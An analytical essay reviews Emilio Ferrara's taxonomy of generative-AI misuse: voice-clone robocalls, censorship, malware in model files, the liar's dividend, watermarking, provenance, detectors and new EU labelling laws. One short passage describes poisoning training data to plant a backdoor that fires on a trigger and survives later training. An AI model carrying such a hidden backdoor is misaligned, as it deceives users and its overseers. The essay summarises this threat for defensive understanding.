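In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told Democrats to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the calls and said he wanted to warn the country about AI. US regulators fined him $6 million, but in 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

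Ferrara uses the case to show how cheaply someone can imitate a trusted voice and how slowly a correction follows. He also notes that the authorities pursued the phone company that carried the calls as well as the content. These are good points, but the case doesn't show that the calls kept anyone from voting. Biden easily won the primary as a write-in candidate, though the calls may still have had a small effect, since nobody knows how many people would have voted without them.

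Kramer's explanation also makes the calls hard to classify in a taxonomy based on intent. Voters heard the same plainly deceptive message whatever his motive. If he was telling the truth, he wanted to expose a danger, an aim that isn't deception, propaganda or dishonesty. Otherwise, the calls were probably an ordinary attempt to depress turnout.

### Surveillance, censorship and synthetic environments

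Ferrara uses his strongest language in the 2024 article for harm to society and infrastructure, where he thinks misuse could have its "most catastrophic consequences", but these scenarios have the least evidence.

On surveillance, Ferrara writes that generative AI will make facial recognition more accurate and that, combined with online data, such systems could predict what people will do. But the same article describes recognising patterns and making predictions as the work of traditional AI, in contrast to systems that create new content. An LLM could still help a government, for instance by summarising millions of intercepted messages that no police force has the staff to read. The article doesn't discuss that use, which seems a more direct danger from generative AI than better face matching.

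The censorship scenario is more convincing because it requires no new capability. A model that can find and remove violent threats can also find and remove criticism of the president if someone changes its instructions. Ferrara worries that authoritarian governments will use such systems to suppress dissent and promote a single account of events.

Censorship can also affect a chatbot that no one has censored directly. NPR describes a recent study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. They attribute it to government control of the press, which also shapes what models say in that language. This case doesn't fit easily into Ferrara's taxonomy of harmful uses, because people who censored newspapers years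 ago may not have had AI in mind.

In the scenario about synthetic environments, companies or political groups use virtual and augmented reality to steer people, using anything from adjusted advertisements to entire invented worlds. Ferrara gives no example of anyone doing so. The article includes a generated picture that hides the word "OBEY" in an optical illusion, to suggest that AI could automate subliminal messages. The picture shows that a model can hide a word, but not that the word makes viewers more obedient.

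Ferrara spends only a couple of sentences on markets and elections. He suggests that manipulated opinion could affect stock prices and election results, but doesn't say how large a campaign would have to be or what would stop investors from checking the news. The New Hampshire case does at least show that someone tried to influence an election.

### Malware and compromised model files

The abstract lists "the eerie creation of sophisticated malware" among the article's topics, and the conclusion refers to LLMs as intermediaries for malware attacks, but the body has no section on either. The closest example is a table entry in which an LLM writes a fake virus-removal guide that tells readers to download malicious software, which the LLM did not write.

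On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. This supports Ferrara's general argument about falling costs much better than it supports the abstract's more exotic suggestion that AI will invent sophisticated new weapons. A hospital or water company may already know how to stop most of these attacks and still suffer, because attackers now try to exploit a weakness sooner after it is discovered.

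The 2026 paper adds a different danger, malware hidden in model files. Ferrara cites security reports from 2025 about malicious files that attackers had uploaded to a major site for sharing AI models. Attackers have long hidden malware in other types of files, and some model files can also contain ordinary program code, which runs when a user loads the model. A developer who thinks she is downloading a translation model may install malware just by loading it, even if the model never generates anything, and scanners don't always catch it.

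Attackers can also poison a model's training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ferrara notes that this behaviour can survive later training and that users may mistake it for the way the system normally works. A backdoor can be harder to detect than a fake receipt because the model may pass every ordinary test.

### How Ferrara revised the scheme

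In *What Are The Risks of Living in a GenAI Synthetic Reality?* (November 2024), Ferrara kept the four harms and three intents but renamed some of them. "Harm to the person" became "personal loss", which may not be an improvement, because it suggests bereavement or theft and the category still covers defamation and invasion of privacy. Ferrara also shifted his focus from individual fakes to "personalized synthetic realities", in which each person sees a version of the world suited to their own wishes or someone else's purposes.

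In the January 2026 revision, Ferrara expands personal loss to include sexual deepfakes, harassment and psychological distress, which fills some of the gaps in the original. He also adds a fifth category that spans the other four, *epistemic and institutional integrity*, meaning society's ability to establish what is true. For example, a forged contract causes a financial loss to whoever signs it, but also makes every other contract a little more expensive to check. Ferrara calls that wider cost an "epistemic tax".

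Intent has become less important in the new version. The 2026 paper mentions propaganda and deception as examples of "misuse vectors", and dishonesty has dropped out of the description. In place of the old columns, the paper mostly relies on four layers:

- *Content* is the fake text, image, recording or video.
- *Identity* is the real or invented person it seems to come from.
- *Interaction* is a conversation that adapts to the target.
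- *Institutions* are the courts, banks, newsrooms and election offices that have to decide what to believe.

The layers, like the tactics that Marchal and colleagues recorded, are easier to apply than the intents. The New Hampshire calls had fake content and a fake identity, and they targeted an election. They involved no interaction, because a recording can't answer questions. A romance scam run by a chatbot depends heavily on interaction, so checking its photographs may not be enough to stop it.

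Ferrara also makes the stronger claim that the layers reinforce one another until cheap fakes produce "systemic epistemic failure". The paper's cases don't establish this. Ferrara chose them to illustrate different mechanisms, and each is a separate incident in which a company, platform or regulator eventually worked out what had happened.

### Dismissing true evidence

Ferrara's "generative AI paradox" is that fakes may do the most damage by making people stop believing real things. In the November 2024 version, people come to assume that all digital content is synthetic and trust only what they have witnessed. The 2026 version adds that this response could be rational.

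Suppose a reporter receives 100 convincing video clips a year, of which 95 are genuine. If cheap tools add another 90 fakes that she can't tell apart from the rest, only half of the 190 clips are genuine, and she would be right to trust each one much less, including those from honest witnesses.

The example assumes she has only the clip to go on. In practice she can phone the person who filmed it, look for a second camera angle or ask whether the witness was in town. When fakes are easy to make, it is sensible to discount anonymous clips heavily and well-sourced ones only slightly. Discounting *all* digital evidence heavily would be a mistake, although busy or distrustful people may make it.

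Guilty people can take advantage of that doubt. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this tactic in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a political scandal, and some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. The false denial won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen video of it.

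That is reassuring about video, but the experiments predate tools such as Sora 2. People may have trusted the footage because they thought video was hard to fake, a belief Ferrara expects to disappear. Ferrara predicts more of these strategic denials, slower corrections, and higher checking costs for institutions, but the 2026 paper gives no baseline figures for any of them. Repeating the video experiment now would be a cheap way to find out whether the denials have begun to work.

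## The proposed countermeasures and their limits

The 2024 article ends with six measures against abuse: proof of identity, authentication protocols, audience disclaimers, content labelling, source verification and provenance, and digital watermarking. Ferrara defines each one and adds a few bullet points. He doesn't match them to the cells of his matrix, although he offered the matrix as a way to choose specific defences.

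In the December 2023 summary, Ferrara named the exploration of "potential mitigation strategies" as a gap in the research, although the October 2023 preprint already included the list of countermeasures. The two are reasonably consistent, because the list names types of tools and the article reports no test of whether any of them reduces fraud or deception.

### What the six measures check

*Proof of identity* establishes who someone is, but the article's examples prove different things. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for software, shows at best that a human is present, which doesn't rule out a scammer, since most scammers are human. OpenID lets people sign in to one site with an account from another, so a successful login shows that someone controls that account. A biometric check shows only that a face or voice closely matches the one on record, and a good clone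 may also match closely enough to pass.

*Authentication protocols* check whether a message or request comes from someone entitled to make it. In cryptographic protocols, the sender signs the message with a secret key and the recipient checks the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed that exact message, but not that the signer owned the key or hadn't been deceived. In the Hong Kong fraud, a deceived employee with the authority to send the money did so, and authenticating that employee would not have prevented it.

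*Audience disclaimers* tell people that an algorithm produced what they see or hear. *Content labels* overlap heavily with disclaimers, but attach the information to the item itself as a visible tag, a sound or metadata (information stored in the file alongside the picture or recording). In both cases, finding a notice proves only that someone attached it. Anyone can crop out a visible tag, and a screenshot usually doesn't keep the original metadata. Even an accurate label doesn't show whether the content is true. An AI-written summary of a court ruling may be accurate, and a real photograph of a flood may have a caption naming the wrong city.

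*Provenance* is a record of where an item came from and how it changed. A camera can sign a picture at the moment of capture, and editing software can add a signed entry for each change. If the chain of signatures is intact, the file came from that camera and nobody has altered it outside the recorded steps, though the photographer may still have staged the scene. In the 2026 paper, Ferrara adds that attackers can compromise the device before capture, that metadata can disappear in transit, and that audiences may have no convenient way to check it. The 2024 article suggests using a blockchain, a shared ledger designed to prevent anyone from secretly changing old entries, but this would not correct an entry that was false when it was recorded.

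*Digital watermarking* puts a signal in the content itself, so it can survive the loss of metadata. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) groups the methods for text by whether developers apply them before, during or after training, or while the model is choosing its next word. In one common method of the last type, the model uses a secret key to split its vocabulary into two halves before each word, and slightly favours one half. An ordinary text of 200 words contains about 100 favoured words, give or take 7. A count of 140 is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so anyone with the key can conclude that the model probably wrote the text. If someone asks a different model to reword it, the count falls back towards 100.

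Ferrara wants watermarks to identify AI-generated content and to reveal any alteration. A mark that identifies AI content has to survive cropping, compression and rewording, so revealing those changes requires a second mark that breaks when they are made. A file could contain both, but Ferrara treats them as a single tool.

### Proving content genuine and marking it synthetic

Disclaimers, AI labels and AI watermarks mark content as synthetic, while signatures and provenance records can authenticate genuine content. The difference matters most when a check finds no mark or signature. A forger who wants a fake video to look real will leave off the AI mark, so an unmarked video could be real or fake. But the forger can't add a broadcaster's signature without the broadcaster's secret key. If the broadcaster signs everything it publishes and viewers know this, an unsigned clip with its logo is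 suspicious whatever software produced it.

Ferrara cautions that most of the six measures would work only for "complying actors", people and organisations willing to follow the rules. He doesn't name the exceptions. The measures differ in whose cooperation they need. A disclaimer has to be added by whoever publishes the fake, so it is nearly useless against a criminal. Watermarks depend on the developer, and can therefore catch a criminal who uses a law-abiding company's product and doesn't remove the mark. Identity checks, authentication and provenance mostly need the cooperation of honest people, who have a reason to give it. For example, a bank can refuse any transfer that lacks a valid approval.

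The caveat is therefore too pessimistic about some of the measures, but only where someone can insist on the check, which most people who answer a phone can't do.

### A cloned voice on the phone

Suppose a mother gets a call from an unknown number. A clone of her son's voice says that he has crashed a car and lost his phone, and that he needs $8,000 for a lawyer within the hour. The table shows how each of the six measures applies to this call.

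| Measure | What could protect the mother | Why it probably fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Someone verifies who is speaking | An ordinary call includes no such check, and a voice comparison might accept the clone |
| Authentication protocols | Her son's phone signs the call | She expects no signature, and the lost phone explains the strange number |
| Audience disclaimers | The caller announces that the voice is synthetic | The scammer leaves out the announcement |
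| Content labelling | The voice tool adds an audible cue or metadata | The scammer can cut the cue, and a call doesn't transmit the file's metadata |
| Provenance | A signed record shows where the audio came from | Her son's real calls have no such record either |
| Watermarking | The tool adds an inaudible signal, which her phone detects | The tool may add no signal, the phone line may damage it, or her phone may lack the right detector |

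Of the proposed countermeasures, watermarking comes closest to helping a mother who gets a call in a synthetic version of her son's voice. If a watermark were detected, she would know the call was fake, since her son has no reason to use a synthetic voice. But every step has to work while she is on the phone. If any step fails, she hears nothing unusual and may take that as a sign that the call is real.

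She would do better to hang up and call her son on the number she already has. The scammer controls the voice and story on the incoming call, but usually doesn't control which phone rings when she dials. If her son answers from the library, the fraud fails. This works equally well against a voice clone from a responsible company, a clone from a tool that doesn't mark its output, and a talented human mimic.

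Calling back can fail too. The scammer has already said that the son's phone is lost, the son may be in a lecture with his phone off, and a more determined criminal may have hijacked his number. His mother may then have to call his flatmate or the police station where he is supposedly being held, using a number she looks up herself. This check is still far cheaper than a new system of watermark detectors. It is also a form of authentication, although the 2024 article's examples of authentication are blockchains, tokens and cryptography.

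### What a flagged item means

The six measures don't include software that examines unmarked content for traces of AI. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* calls these tools "post-hoc detectors" and describes them as machine learning models that look for patterns typical of AI output. They appeal to anyone facing forgers who won't mark their content, but a high accuracy figure can mislead when forgeries are rare.

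In a hypothetical example, a company receives 10,000 expense receipts, of which 200 (2%) are forgeries. Its detector catches 95% of forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of genuine receipts, so it flags 190 forgeries and 490 of the 9,800 genuine receipts. Only about 28% of the 680 flagged receipts are forgeries, so if a manager accused the employee behind each one, most of those accusations would be wrong.

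The detector would still save work, because checking the 680 flagged receipts by other means would find nearly all the forgeries. If 20% of the receipts were forgeries, about 83% of those flagged by the same software would be fake. A manager therefore can't interpret a flag from the vendor's accuracy figures without also estimating how common forgery is in that company. Forgers can also test their fakes against a detector until one gets through, so a detector that was 95% accurate last year may be less accurate now. Consistent with these limits, Ferrara recommends in the 2026 paper that institutions treat detection as probabilistic evidence and that detectors report their uncertainty.

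### The call for risk-benefit analysis

In the 2024 article, Ferrara also asks for "a comprehensive risk-benefit analysis" before anyone deploys a generative AI system. A table pairs eleven opportunities with dangers. For example, generated medical images can train students without exposing patients' records, but can also support insurance fraud. Real-time translation helps people communicate, but deliberately misleading translations could start conflicts.

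The pairs are sensible, but Ferrara provides no way to weigh them. The table has no probabilities or estimates of harm, and it doesn't show who benefits and who is harmed. Many pairs also join a beneficial use and a harmful use that depend on separate decisions. For example, a museum that uses AI to restore a damaged painting hardly helps an art forger, who already has access to image generators, so cancelling the restoration would do little to prevent forgery.

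A company needs to estimate the *additional* harm from its own decision. A company about to sell voice cloning could estimate how many buyers would use the product for fraud, how much better it is than the free tools those buyers would otherwise use, and how many of them would give up if it required a live recording of the speaker's consent. The company could then compare the remaining harm with the value to, say, people losing their voices to illness. The estimates would be rough, but the company could at least see which one mattered most.

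The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* offers a better starting point, because it compares the advantages that AI gives attackers and defenders for each malicious use. It concludes that people have exaggerated some of the risks, but that others are real and current defences against them are inadequate. Even this method requires evidence about effects, which is scarce. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports on generative AI's harms to the information environment, published between 2019 and 2024, and found that few measured impact. A full risk-benefit analysis of the kind Ferrara wants would have been mostly guesswork in 2024, and for many uses it still would be.

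### Marking and labelling in late 2026

Companies have made more progress in adding marks than in making them hard to remove. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, Anthropic puts statistical watermarks in Claude's text, Google uses its SynthID watermark in Gemini, and OpenAI is testing watermarks for ChatGPT. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* says that research on text watermarks has done little theoretical work on interoperability, which roughly means whether different systems can work with one another's marks. Without it, a teacher or editor may have to try a separate detector for each company.

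The best recent review of audio techniques is *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (2026), by Serra, Araz and colleagues, which the European Commission paid for. They found that no single technique meets all the requirements of EU law. Metadata is easy to add but also easy to strip, and audio watermarks have problems with robustness and interoperability. Fingerprinting, which compares a recording with a database of known ones, can't identify new or modified AI audio. Software that looks for traces of a particular generator doesn't generalise well to others. They recommend combining signed metadata, watermarks and forensic detection. They based their conclusions on published research, a questionnaire and interviews with more than a dozen experts, so the review is a judgement about the state of the field and doesn't include a removal rate for any particular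 watermark.

Hanqing Guo, who studies watermark robustness at the University of Hawaii, says in The Innovator's *Generative Watermarking* that no watermark is perfectly robust and that an attacker might re-record the output or run it through a second generative model. A scammer who plays a cloned voice over a phone line does something similar to re-recording it, even without meaning to remove the watermark.

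C2PA, the main open standard for provenance, attaches signed records to media files. Ferrara proposes tracking "authenticity coverage", the share of widely seen media with verifiable provenance. This measure would be useful, but the 2026 paper gives no current value for it.

Since 2 August 2026, European law has required companies providing new generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can read, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Organisations and professionals who use these systems have a separate duty to visibly or audibly label deepfakes, as well as some unreviewed text on matters of public interest.

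The labelling duty doesn't cover personal, non-professional use, and the Commission's own example of such use is someone who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from an activity counts as a professional. A full-time phone scammer may therefore have a legal duty to disclose that the voice is fake, which is a clear example of the complying-actor problem.

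A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the law. By 18 November it had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission (2026), up from about 190 at the end of July. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the part on marking, as has the voice-cloning company Resemble.ai. The image company Midjourney and the voice company ElevenLabs weren't on the list. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way.

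According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, the code asks signatories to preserve existing metadata marks where feasible and to forbid users from deliberately stripping them. The first rule should keep software from destroying provenance data by accident, but the second will do little to deter swindlers. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) includes tools for finding marks and labels in the output of image generators, which outsiders can use to check the companies.

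China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require both noticeable labels and metadata, and platforms must check for the metadata and warn users about content that appears synthetic. The United States has no federal watermarking requirement.

Sexual deepfakes don't depend on deception, so marking them would do little for their victims. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes a different legal approach, an EU ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban has been in force since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. It covers systems built for this purpose, as well as general systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which introduced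 the ban, mentions filtering, refusal training and abuse detection as possible safeguards. The AI Act applies to the maker of such an app, but probably not to a pupil who uses it on a classmate's photograph, because that use is personal. Other laws may still apply to the pupil.

The American TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. For a schoolgirl, this is better than having to persuade a help desk to act, but her whole school can still see and save the picture for up to 48 hours after she reports it.

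### Ferrara's layered proposal

By January 2026, Ferrara had replaced a plain list of tools with a "stack" of five defences: provenance, platform governance, redesigned institutional procedures, public resilience and accountability. His reasons are that detection fails when attackers adapt, watermarks miss content from unmarked systems, and takedowns come late.

Ferrara gives provenance a narrower role than in 2024. He would start with the material where authenticity matters most, such as official announcements, election information, court evidence and payment approvals, and he accepts that much of the internet will remain unverified. The task is much more manageable when it involves vouching for genuine content rather than marking fakes, because an election office can sign all its own notices without relying on trolls to label forged ones.

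Platforms would add what Ferrara calls friction. They might slow the spread of unverified video during an election, limit how much new accounts can post, or add a step before users share something that is spreading fast. A platform can do this without knowing which videos are fake. But friction also slows true reports, and an account that a witness opens to post footage of police violence looks much like a new propaganda account. The paper doesn't estimate how often that would happen.

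Ferrara's most important proposal is that institutions move from "artifact-based trust", which relies on a face, voice or document that seems authentic, to "process-based trust", which relies on how a request or piece of evidence reached them. A finance department could require a second person to approve any large transfer after calling the requester on a number from the company directory. In the Hong Kong case, that call would have gone to the real executive, however convincing the fake meeting was. The mother who calls her son back applies the same principle.

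Procedures need to be independent of what they check. More paperwork from the Hong Kong fraudsters would only have made their request more convincing. Staff also have to follow the procedure when someone who sounds like the chief executive is pressing them to hurry, so the real chief executive has to accept the same checks.

Ferrara recommends that the public adopt habits such as using official channels for critical information and being wary of urgent or emotional appeals, but he says ordinary people can't be expected to authenticate everything they see. To improve accountability, he suggests disclosure rules for synthetic political advertising, quick responses to impersonation, and minimum authentication standards for election messages and large payments. These measures would put more of the work on organisations that have the resources to do it.

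The 2026 paper doesn't test the stack of countermeasures or rank its parts by cost, so a small charity with one part-time bookkeeper can't use it to decide what to do first. Judging by the fraud cases, calling back before making any unusual payment is a good candidate. Ferrara recognizes that stricter checks may make it harder for people without a verified identity, a lawyer or access to the right tools to get true evidence accepted, and he asks researchers to measure who bears that burden.
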